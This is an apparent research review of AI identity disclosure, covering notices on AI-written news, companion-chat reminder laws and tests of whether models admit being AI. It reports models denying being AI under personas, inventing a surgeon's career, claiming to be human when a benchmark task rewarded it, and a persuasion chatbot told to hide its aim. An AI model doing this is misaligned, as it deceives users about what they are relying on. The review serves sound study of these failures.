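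In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The articles carried no notice of this, a one-line notice or a detailed one. After each article, readers could use a token to see its source. They believed that their tokens were limited, which gave them a reason not to check every article.

Readers checked sources more often with the one-line notice than with none, and most often with the detailed notice. Only the detailed notice reduced their trust in the news and their willingness to subscribe, even though it gave an address for reporting errors and said a human editor had reviewed the article.

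Readers may have trusted lightly edited articles less with the detailed notice because it made AI seem to have done more of the work, rather than because it was longer. For those articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer in the editing process, while the detailed notice listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. The researchers also told participants to read the notices, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would normally read the longer one.

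The effect of a notice can also depend on what it labels. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested labels on social media posts with 60 high school students in Henan, China. A simple label identifying an account as an AI bot increased students' trust in the bot and their willingness to interact with it. A simple label on an AI-generated news image reduced their trust in the post. Perhaps the students didn't mind chatting with a machine but wanted news images to be real.

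More detailed labels didn't improve on either result. Explaining that a large language model powered the bot didn't significantly increase trust compared with no label. A longer label on the images, which also advised students to judge them carefully, made students less willing to share the posts. Students who spent more time online responded better to the detailed labels than those who spent less. The study had only 54 usable questionnaires and made many comparisons, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

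About two-thirds of the news readers preferred the detailed notice, although it lowered their trust. Most of those who preferred a one-line notice wanted the option to open the details. A short notice with more detail on request seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the short part includes the most important fact. Hardly anybody clicked the "Sponsored" link in the advertising experiment, so a company that put its chatbot's purpose behind such a link would hide it from nearly everyone.

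### What to disclose, and the cost to legitimate campaigns

The evidence favours telling people a chatbot's purpose whenever it isn't already clear, in words that connect it to what the chatbot will say. This evidence comes mainly from one experiment about politics, though, and the result for e-books was much less encouraging. Disclosing that the system is an AI is worthwhile where people might mistake it for a person. General warnings that the system can make mistakes have the weakest support.

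Disclosing purpose also has disadvantages for organisations with good aims. Suppose a health service uses a chatbot to encourage flu vaccination. If a notice halved the chatbot's influence, as in the UK experiment, the service would need about twice as many conversations to change opinion by the same total amount. It might also lose goodwill. In that experiment, people who saw the purpose notice rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than those who saw only the AI label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

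Some of this disapproval may have been a response to the secrecy. An honest health service wouldn't tell its chatbot to hide its goal, so its notice would be less alarming. An experiment with a chatbot that is open about trying to persuade could show how much disapproval remains.

Making a chatbot less persuasive could help or harm people, depending on what it tells them. The notice protects people if it makes them more careful with misleading claims, but it could leave them worse off if it makes them dismiss sound evidence about a vaccine because the source has an aim. The UK study measured how far opinions moved, but not whether they became more accurate. Researchers could test whether the notice helps people tell true claims from false ones by having a chatbot make both.

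A voluntary rule would disadvantage honest campaigns, much as it would the lender that identifies its bot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a deployer could mislead users about its purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest building on the EU's rules for political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor but don't cover chatbots. An auditor could compare the disclosure with the system prompt and catch a campaign that called its chatbot neutral while instructing it to persuade people.

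## Evidence on repeated reminders in companion chats

The AI label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gave people little information they didn't already have. Users of companion chatbots may also know they are talking to an AI, yet several laws require operators to repeat a similar message every few hours.

### The case for fixed reminders

Supporters of repeated reminders point to how long and intimate companion chats can become. In *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), Washington State legislators found that companion chatbots can sustain "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive conversations" that may influence users' beliefs, feelings and behaviour. They also found that these systems can imitate empathy, affection and intimacy in a way that social media and video games can't. They therefore wanted disclosure to be "ongoing".

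The legislators were most worried about minors, who they thought were more likely to forget the difference between a person and a machine. They feared this could lead to emotional dependency or reinforce thoughts of self-harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) records similar concerns. The bill's author cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after forming an unhealthy attachment to a companion chatbot. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argued that companion chatbots don't teach young people to handle conflict and differing views the way real relationships do.

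New York legislator Alex Bores made a more careful case, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He accepted that users know the companion is an AI, but said they start to treat it like a human and react to it emotionally in the same way. This is plausible, since readers can cry over a character in a novel without believing the character exists. A reminder might bring the fact that the companion is an AI back to mind when the user isn't thinking about it.

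Supporters offered much less evidence that a reminder would have this effect. The letters quoted by the California committee mostly describe the dangers of companion chatbots, and the state's paediatricians praised a different provision in theirs, a ban on unpredictable rewards. Business groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called periodic reminders "unnecessary" for general-purpose models. The bill originally required reminders every three hours for all users. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments limited the reminders to known minors and weakened other provisions, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result.

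### An argument that reminders could backfire

The main argument against mandatory reminders comes from Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026, draws on other research and doesn't report a test of reminders.

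UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. According to the paper, people confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human, and confiding makes them feel closer to it, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment. For someone who is already isolated, being told that their only source of support isn't a person could also make them feel more alone.

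Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think reminders could be useful in some contexts, and they want researchers to find out when operators should send or withhold them.

### Users who know and become attached anyway

There is good evidence that people can become attached to something they know is a machine. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. They used a language model to select posts that teenagers had probably written, although they couldn't verify anyone's age. Knowing the companion was artificial didn't prevent users from feeling guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

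Namvarpour and colleagues suggest three reasons why a companion can feel like a partner in a relationship. It responds to what the user has just said, it appears to share a history with them, and it has a recognisable personality. None of these requires the user to believe the companion is human, so a reminder that it isn't would not change any of them.

Reddit posts show that people can become attached to an AI while knowing that it is one. They don't show that this knowledge makes no difference, because they can't show how many people avoid becoming attached as a result of it. Somebody who loses interest for that reason is unlikely to write about the relationship.

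An experiment suggests it does make some difference. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German university students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real people or from an AI playing fictional students. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, whichever was true.

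Participants who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter replies, but they still formed some bond. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are therefore right that awareness doesn't prevent attachment, but awareness does seem to reduce it, at least in a first conversation. This supports showing a notice at the start to people who might otherwise think they are talking to a person.

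The experiment is much weaker evidence for repeating the notice, because it compared people who believed their partner was human with people who believed it was an AI. A companion user seeing a fifth reminder already knows they are talking to an AI. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, who are among those the critics of reminders worry about most.

### Whether people confide more in a machine

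Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots because they don't expect a chatbot to judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. Some evidence links confiding to dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants expressed dependence after telling a companion about their problems and receiving support. But people who already depend on a companion have more reason to confide in it, so the dependence may have come first.

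Experiments have had mixed results on whether people confide more in a machine than in a person. In several earlier experiments, people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information. Two recent experiments found no such effect.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Twenty-two adults each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, so the longer answers weren't more intimate in every respect.

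Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. How the researchers introduced each chatbot apparently affected people's behaviour even when they didn't believe the introduction. This somewhat supports Bores's argument, since a reminder might also change how people behave without changing what they believe. But the experiment was very small, the conversations were short, and the questions covered fairly neutral topics such as work and health.

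The second experiment was larger but used an imagined conversation. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. The script was the same for everyone, but some people imagined a doctor in person, some a doctor online and some a chatbot. The table gives the average score for each measure, and a higher score means more of what was measured.

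| Consultation | Willingness to disclose | Feeling less constrained | Belief that they had chatted with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, online | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

People were least willing to disclose to the chatbot. They were significantly more willing to disclose to a doctor face to face than to either the online doctor or the chatbot. The fairer comparison is between the chatbot and the online doctor, because both conversations took place on a screen, and that 0.37-point gap wasn't statistically significant. Many people in the online doctor group seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine, which could have hidden a larger difference. Still, nothing in the results suggests that people felt freer to disclose to the chatbot.

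A medical consultation may also differ from a companion chat because patients may worry about who will read their answers or whether a chatbot can be trusted with a diagnosis. Companion users have chosen to talk to a machine, so they probably include an unusually high share of people who find machines easier to confide in. Campos-Castillo could therefore be right about them even if most people would rather confide in a human.

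The claim that reminders increase confiding has a more basic problem. If users already know that the companion is an AI, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with secrets. It could affect them only by making them think about the fact more, which could just as easily make them feel less attached, as Bores hopes. Only an experiment with reminders can show which effect is stronger.

### Reminders at lonely moments

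Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also refer to a "bittersweet paradox", in which people receive real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* described this while sharing personal difficulties, saying "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI" and that it felt like having no one else. Negative emotions often occurred alongside emotional dependence in that study.

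This shows that the thought can hurt, but it occurred to the participant during an ordinary conversation, not in an experiment on reminders. An automatic notice might cause the same sadness in someone who hadn't been thinking about it. The notice might also add little for someone who thinks about it constantly, or have no effect because users have stopped reading the notices.

The most serious concern is suicide. Campos-Castillo warns that telling vulnerable users their companion can't be reached in this reality could lead some to think of leaving this reality to join it. She bases this partly on the final message of a young person who died. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview with Campos-Castillo, also mentions two teenagers who had shown an interest in "shifting" to alternate realities. She acknowledges that stress and mental health problems may have caused both that interest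 and the chatbot use. These cases can't show whether reminders make suicide more or less likely, but they are a good reason to word reminders carefully and monitor users in any trial.

The risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point out, but a three-hour timer does not take the subject into account. A reminder during a chat about a television series is less likely to upset somebody than one that appears just after they have written about a bereavement.

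Wording could matter as well. The enacted text, in New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, requires the reminder to state only that the user isn't communicating with a human, although Higley reports that it must also say the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Operators can therefore leave out the sentence about emotion. Leaving it out seems sensible until somebody has tested it, because users could take it as a comment on the relationship as well as a fact about the software.

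### What AI self-descriptions did to liking and trust

A chatbot can also use its own messages to remind people what it is. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tested this as one of 16 chatbot behaviours. A language model wrote both sides of 2,240 short conversations, and human participants rated the chatbot in each. In some conversations the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI whenever this was relevant. In others it claimed to have emotions, described a personal history or called the user "my darling".

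In the first study, with 628 American adults, statements that the chatbot was an AI made people like it less and lowered their cognitive trust, the willingness to rely on it for information and help. Anthis and colleagues don't report a significant effect on affective trust, the willingness to be emotionally vulnerable with the chatbot, which is the kind of trust lawmakers are most concerned about. On this evidence, a reminder could make a companion less useful without making users less attached to it.

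The study could easily have missed an effect on affective trust, though. Participants gave fewer than 500 ratings of the relevant conversations that contained AI statements, and Anthis and colleagues say they had limited power to compare individual behaviours. A second study, with 3,646 people in four countries, produced broadly similar results for individual behaviours.

A bigger problem is that the participants were reading somebody else's conversation. They rated chatbots that claimed a romantic relationship with the user as less likeable, less humanlike and less trustworthy. Yet many people seek out romantic companions and grow fond of them. Outside readers' reactions seem to be a poor guide to how users feel about affection, and the same may be true of reminders. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits what they can conclude about direct users.

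### How many reminders a three-hour rule produces

The number of reminders people see depends on how an operator counts the hours. Suppose one adult talks to a companion for 45 minutes at 8 am, noon, 4 pm and 8 pm, three hours in all, and another has a single four-hour conversation in the evening. The table gives the total number of notices in the day, including the first.

| How the operator counts | Four 45-minute sessions | One four-hour session |
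|---|---|---|
| Each session is a new interaction and starts with a notice | 4 | 2 |
| Each session is a new interaction, but the opening notice appears only once a day | 1 | 2 |
| Conversation time adds up over the day, after one opening notice | 1, or 2 if a reminder appears just as the last session ends | 2 |
| The clock also runs between sessions, and any overdue reminder appears when the user returns | 4 | 2 |

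The person with one long conversation sees two notices under every method, while the person with four short ones sees between one and four, depending on the method. Published descriptions of New York's law already differ on how often the notice must appear. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a law firm's summary, describes a notice at the beginning of each interaction, which could mean four for the second person. New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's summary describes a notice at least once a day and another for chats of more than three hours, which would mean one. The statute's daily limit on the opening notice supports the lower number.

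Washington's rule for all users refers to "continued interaction", while its hourly rule for minors refers to "continuous interaction". A lawyer could argue from this difference that a break restarts the hourly count for minors. On that reading, a 15-year-old who had four separate 45-minute sessions would get no hourly reminders, while one who chatted for four hours without a break would get three after the opening notice.

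The methods also differ in when notices appear. If every session starts with one, the person with four short sessions sees four a day, but none of them interrupts a conversation, including a painful one. That is nearly 1,500 notices a year, which gives the user many opportunities to habituate to them.

### A trial that could settle the question

No published trial appears to have randomly varied the frequency, wording or timing of reminders in companion chats. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call such research a priority, and an earlier experiment shows that similar research is feasible.

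In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. A reminder might reduce that impact if it made the companion seem less humanlike, and a trial could test this.

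Ten minutes a day adds up to only three and a half hours over the three weeks, so a trial of reminders would need heavier users. Researchers could recruit adults who already use a companion for an hour or more a day, including lonely people, and follow them for three months. Everyone would see a notice at the start of each day. The researchers would add up each person's conversation time across sessions and randomly assign people to one of five groups.

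| Group | Additional notices | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The baseline |
| 2 | "You are talking to an AI" after every hour of conversation | Whether reminders have any effect |
| 3 | The same message after every three hours | Whether frequency matters |
| 4 | "Would you like to take a break?" after every hour, with no mention of AI | Whether the fact matters or only the interruption |
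| 5 | The hourly AI message, delayed while the user is discussing something painful | Whether the moment matters |

The researchers would measure attachment, loneliness and contact with other people every few weeks. They would also ask about mood just after a reminder, and ask group 1 at equivalent times. With participants' consent, they could use the chat logs to see whether people confided more or less after a reminder. They would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups.

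Bores's argument would gain strong support if the hourly AI message reduced attachment more than the suggestion to take a break did. If the two worked equally well, the effect would come from the interruption, and lawmakers could require breaks instead. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would be right about timing if the AI message lowered lonely users' mood in group 2 but not in group 5. A fixed timer would then be a poor rule even if reminders reduced attachment on average.

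Such a trial would need clinicians on call and a rule for stopping early if one group became noticeably more distressed. It would be far too small to measure an effect on suicide, and it would leave out minors, whom lawmakers most want to protect. Researchers could test reminders on teenagers later, with their parents' consent, once they knew which versions were safe for adults.

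## Tests of whether AI models say what they are

People who use companion chatbots and would find a timed reminder useless or upsetting can instead ask the chatbot what it is at any time, but this only helps if the answer is true. Leading developers promise honesty, but in tests, models' answers have depended heavily on the role the operator gives them and how the user words the question.

### What developers promise

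Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, in training them. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules, but it is strict about AI identity. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the rule that Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing an AI other than Claude. The wording implies that an operator such as a clinic could rename Claude "Emma", but it would still have to admit to being an AI if a user sincerely wanted to know.

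OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The latest version, from 29 October 2026, has five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Businesses can direct how their applications use the model, but only within boundaries OpenAI sets. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

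Anthropic's rule covers one specific question and specifies what to do about personas. OpenAI's value covers more, including what a model has done and how sure it is, but it is too general to determine how a model should answer when it is playing a character.

If a clinic doesn't want callers to hear its whole system prompt, its model can decline to repeat it without denying that it is an AI. But confidentiality can also hide what a model is trying to do. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was instructed to conceal that it was trying to persuade people, and it could have done so while truthfully answering every question about its identity.

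Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods.

### How a simple persona changes the answer

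In a test published in March 2026, Gausen and colleagues asked six models in text and two in voice whether they were human, varying the wording of the question and the system prompt. For the voice tests, a speech synthesiser asked each question in six voices.

The researchers sorted the replies into three groups. An explicit reply, the only kind counted as disclosure, clearly identified the speaker as an AI. An ambiguous reply avoided the question, as when a model called it "kinda deep for me". A false reply identified the speaker as human, as in "No, I'm Marcus".

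When the system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, most of the text models disclosed that they were AI nearly 100% of the time. The exception was EVI, a model from the company Hume, which disclosed this much less often. When the prompt added a simple persona with a name, sex and age, most of the models disclosed it less than half the time. In a separate test of three models, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found that operators' instructions could also suppress disclosure almost entirely.

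The persona result is more worrying for honest businesses. A clinic might describe its AI receptionist as a friendly young woman called Emma to put callers at ease, without realising that this makes the system less likely to tell them it is an AI.

Speech had no consistent effect on disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while EVI's results varied with the type of prompt. A company that tests its chatbot only in text therefore can't assume the voice version will answer the same way.

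Gausen and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 and an early 2025 version of DeepSeek's chat model. None of the models they tested is still current, and they asked only one question per conversation, always in English.

### Newer models and more realistic questions

A second study by the same team, a few months later, removed several of these limits. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 text models and six speech models in five languages, using questions that people had typed or spoken themselves. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, and no instruction about whether to disclose that it was an AI. The main analysis used only direct questions such as "Are you a bot?"

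Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed in 86% of cases and its older GPT-4o in 13%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed in 92% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. All the Google models had rates among the lowest.

Evasive replies also counted as failures, so a rate of 66% doesn't mean the model claimed to be human the other 34% of the time. It isn't clear whether an evasive reply would break Anthropic's rule. A model that answers "Why do you ask?" hasn't denied being an AI, but it may leave the user believing they have reached a person.

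The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model, accounting for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. The speech figure for wording includes differences in how people sounded. Which language people spoke or wrote in made little difference. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time on a substantial number of questions. Two patients who ask the clinic's system the same thing in slightly different words could therefore get different answers, and neither would have reason to suspect that the wording mattered.

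Models also disclosed less often in scenarios involving scams and other deception than in customer service, although none of the prompts for these tests mentioned disclosure. Asking a model what it is is therefore least reliable in scams and similar situations, where a truthful answer would protect people most.

The researchers also tested the three best text models and the three best speech models after conversations of up to 20 turns. Disclosure rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the model and the subject. OpenAI's GPT-Audio models showed a worrying decline. A clinic that checks only how its system answers at the start of a call could miss a failure to disclose ten minutes later.

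Developers have also replaced many of these models since the tests. The results are better evidence of how much disclosure can vary than of how current products behave.

### Tasks that reward claiming to be human

A model may claim to be human even if the operator doesn't ask it to. *Is This a Bot?* (Wynne, 2026) tested eight flagship models in an agentic benchmark, which measures how AI systems behave while carrying out a task. When the models had no instruction about identity but the task rewarded being human, seven of the eight claimed to be human. Wynne presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

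Some business tasks already reward AI systems for posing as people. In the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, for example, the bot sold far less when it said at the start of the call that it was a bot. An AI agent judged by sales alone would do better by posing as a person, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

Wynne found this behavior in seven of eight models, but a company can't use that figure to estimate how often its own agent would do the same, because it is a share of models and not of conversations. The result still shows that an auditor would have to watch the agent at work as well as check its system prompt for orders to deceive.

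Wynne asked the workshop who should be responsible for closing the gap. The developer seems the better candidate when the operator has said nothing about identity, because the behaviour comes from the model's defaults. But the operator chooses the goal and can see the transcripts, so it should also be responsible if it doesn't correct the agent's claims.

### Models that describe a medical career

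People may ask a question that an AI can't answer truthfully without revealing what it is, even if they don't ask whether they are talking to an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models (models that developers release for others to run) how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three questions about their reasoning and its limits.

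The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no persona or when the prompt described them as AI assistants, but in 36.2% when they had a professional persona. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. On the first question alone, the rate for the neurosurgeon was only 3.8%. In one conversation, a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

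This is a serious failure because a patient who asks about a surgeon's training is probably deciding whether to trust the advice, and the invented career gives them a false reason to trust it. Cautious language doesn't solve the problem, since the same model also admitted uncertainty and limitations while maintaining the false account.

Larger models weren't reliably more honest. Averages for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% across the professional personas, and model size, measured in parameters, explained very little of the difference.

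Diep then tried changing the neurosurgeon prompt to see whether the models could keep the role and still disclose.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Describing the role as role-play | 12.4% |
| Adding "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

A general instruction to be honest barely increased disclosure, while a sentence about the model's own nature nearly tripled it. This suggests that specific rules like Anthropic's work better than broad values, at least in a system prompt. Adding such a sentence is also an easy improvement for honest operators to try, but they would need to test it on the model they use, because its effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another.

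The comparison between professions is less reliable. Diep wrote only one prompt for each. The neurosurgeon prompt mentioned 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser prompt described helping hundreds of clients, so the difference may come from these details rather than the profession. An answer also counted as disclosure if the model mentioned being an AI and then carried on in character, so some answers that passed could still have confused a reader.

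### The case for answering on request

Gausen and colleagues think every conversational AI should, at a minimum, answer truthfully when asked directly what it is, in addition to the use of labels and watermarks. EU guidelines already include this expectation for providers.

One argument for this minimum is that it doesn't depend on the interface. A model that answers truthfully protects users even when a business has forgotten the label. This is especially useful on the phone, where there is no screen to show a label.

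If an AI says what it is only when asked, users can also role-play without interruptions they didn't choose. Regular reminders could spoil an interactive story for someone who already knows that the characters are artificial.

The researchers distinguish identity from role. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity, so the model should always answer truthfully. "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a maths tutor?" are questions about a role, and a model can say yes to either without denying that it is an AI. They also treat "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role. That seems reasonable in a game, but a caller who asks it on a clinic's phone line probably assumes that she is talking to a person, and answering "yes" would confirm her mistake.

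Fiction creates the opposite problem. A user playing a detective might ask a suspect played by the model "Are you human?" as part of the plot. The rule Gausen and colleagues propose would require the model to step out of the story. Anthropic's rule applies only to users who sincerely want to know, so the model could stay in character, but it would have to judge whether the question was sincere. A lonely user who has talked to the same character for months might ask sincerely in words that sound like part of the fiction.

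When a model can't tell whether a user is sincerely asking if it is an AI, it should disclose that it is, because a false answer could leave someone deceived about a relationship or a medical adviser, while an unnecessary disclosure only briefly interrupts a role-play. Patients who ask on the clinic's phone line are almost certainly sincere, since they aren't calling to role-play.

Gausen and colleagues also considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any AI system identify itself. The phrase would be easy to remember and would show that the user was asking sincerely. They rejected it because it would protect only people who had heard of it, an English phrase would work poorly for speakers of other languages, and attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore.

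A model that honestly says it is an AI may still be wrong about which AI it is. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a test of 102 models using 32 questions and requests, such as "What is your name?" The test was partly a check on informal reports, such as one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. A clinic that wants callers to know who supplies its system should therefore name the supplier in the greeting instead of relying on the model to do so.

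### People who never ask

Disclosure on request doesn't protect people who suspect nothing, because they won't ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of kidnapping scams, in which criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the voice is AI-generated.

The researchers accept this, but reply that the rule would still make fraud harder. A criminal would have to risk someone asking the question or spend effort suppressing the answer, and public campaigns could teach more people to ask. The first part of this reply is weak for now because suppressing the answer takes very little effort. It would be stronger if developers made disclosure hard to remove.

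*RealityTest* provides some evidence on how often people would ask. In a survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. But a survey can't count cases where an AI fooled someone completely, because that person has nothing to report.

People who suspect they are talking to an AI don't always ask directly either. The researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries the last part of an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. The table gives the 3,152 replies.

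| What people did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the other party's life or background | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something that would tell a person from an AI | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried to exploit a known weakness of AI | 3.2% | An out-of-place request for a recipe |
| Didn't explicitly test for AI | 37.3% | Checking the story in another way, or ending the conversation |

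Some of the last group had misunderstood the task and written, for example, "I would ask if it was an AI", so the share who would ask directly is probably a little higher. But the researchers had told everyone to find out, whereas in everyday life people have to think of asking themselves and may feel awkward about it. Participants asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. For the same reason, patients might hesitate to ask a receptionist whether she is real.

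A rule limited to direct questions would therefore miss many people who are trying to find out whether they're talking to an AI. Someone may ask "Are you married?" for that reason, and a model can answer with an invented life, as Diep's neurosurgeons show. Developers could extend the rule to any question whose honest answer would reveal an AI, but that would make role-play much harder, since characters in stories are often married. Systems that detect confusion might help people who don't ask at all.

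Teaching people to ask whether they are talking to an AI can also mislead them. Suppose that 100 suspicious callers all ask, and that half are talking to an AI and half to a person. If the AI discloses 92% of the time, like the best text model in *RealityTest*, 54 callers get no admission, and only four of them are talking to an AI. If it discloses 8% of the time, like the worst, 96 get no admission, and 46 of them are talking to an AI. Callers can infer almost nothing from getting no admission in the second case, but those who have learned from a campaign that AI systems admit what they are when asked may take it as proof that they are talking to a person. Developers should therefore make the answers reliable before governments encourage people to trust them.

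### Training models to disclose

Gausen and colleagues suggest several ways to make disclosure more reliable, all of which developers already use for other safety rules.

Developers could reward models during training for being honest about what they are. In reinforcement learning from feedback, people or another AI model score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. But the model might learn to start every reply with "As an AI", which would earn the reward but ruin role-play. The reward could also conflict with others, such as one for being an engaging companion. It is hard to check what a model has learned.

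Developers could also write the rule down and train the model to criticise its own replies against it, a method called constitutional AI. Anyone can read a written principle, and the developer can easily change it. But principles can overlook difficult cases or conflict. For example, a model may have to prioritise either following the operator's instructions or being honest. The 66% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a developer's written commitment doesn't guarantee an explicit answer, although the test can't show how the model would have behaved without one.

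Adversarial training addresses that conflict more directly. The developer collects prompts that have made models hide their identity and trains the model to disclose it despite them. The model should learn that an operator can change its style or area of expertise but not its honesty about being an AI. Covering enough cases is difficult. In *RealityTest*, people's questions were much more varied than machine-written ones, even among direct questions. A model trained mainly on machine-written questions could do well in the developer's own tests and still fail to disclose when members of the public ask.

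Finally, a developer could add an output filter, a separate program that recognises a question about identity and either blocks an evasive reply or triggers a truthful one. The developer can update a filter quickly without retraining the model. But attackers may find wordings that the filter misses, and a filter that reacts only to the words would also interrupt the detective's story. If the filter is a separate component that the operator controls, a dishonest operator can switch it off, so Gausen and colleagues want developers to build it into the model's service.

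Honest operators can act sooner by adding a disclosure instruction to the system prompt, as in Diep's experiment, but this doesn't protect users from dishonest operators. When Gausen and colleagues followed an instruction to always disclose with contrary ones, models disclosed less than 25% of the time.

Whichever method a developer chooses, the clinic should test the finished system with its own greeting, persona and instructions, because a model that reliably says it is an AI when it runs as a plain assistant may not do so as Emma. Staff could collect questions that patients ask, including indirect ones, and try them at the start of a call and again several minutes in.

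## Prototypes and user studies of disclosure that adapts to the conversation

Adaptive disclosure gives a notice when something in the conversation triggers it, such as a sign that the caller thinks the voice belongs to a person. Truthfully answering "Are you human?" doesn't help callers who never ask, and timed reminders also reach callers who don't need them. The European Commission already expects context-aware notices in riskier settings, but companies have few working examples to copy. Researchers have built several prototypes, though most warn people about privacy or manipulation rather than telling them they are talking to an AI.

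### Triggers, content, form and a record

An adaptive system has to recognise a trigger, choose what to say and how, and check whether the person has already heard it. The table gives an example of each main trigger on the clinic's phone line.

| Trigger | What happens on the call | What the system could say |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic | The caller mentions a sexual health problem | "A nurse will read what you tell me. You can speak to her instead." |
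| Request for data or money | The system needs a date of birth | "I need this to find your record. I won't use it for anything else." |
| Change of role | The system moves from booking to symptoms | "I'm an AI. A nurse will check your answers before anyone acts on them." |
| Action about to happen | The system is ready to cancel an appointment | "I'm about to cancel Tuesday at ten. Is that right?" |
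| Sign of confusion | The caller asks how long the receptionist has worked there | "I'm an AI system, so I'm not a member of staff." |

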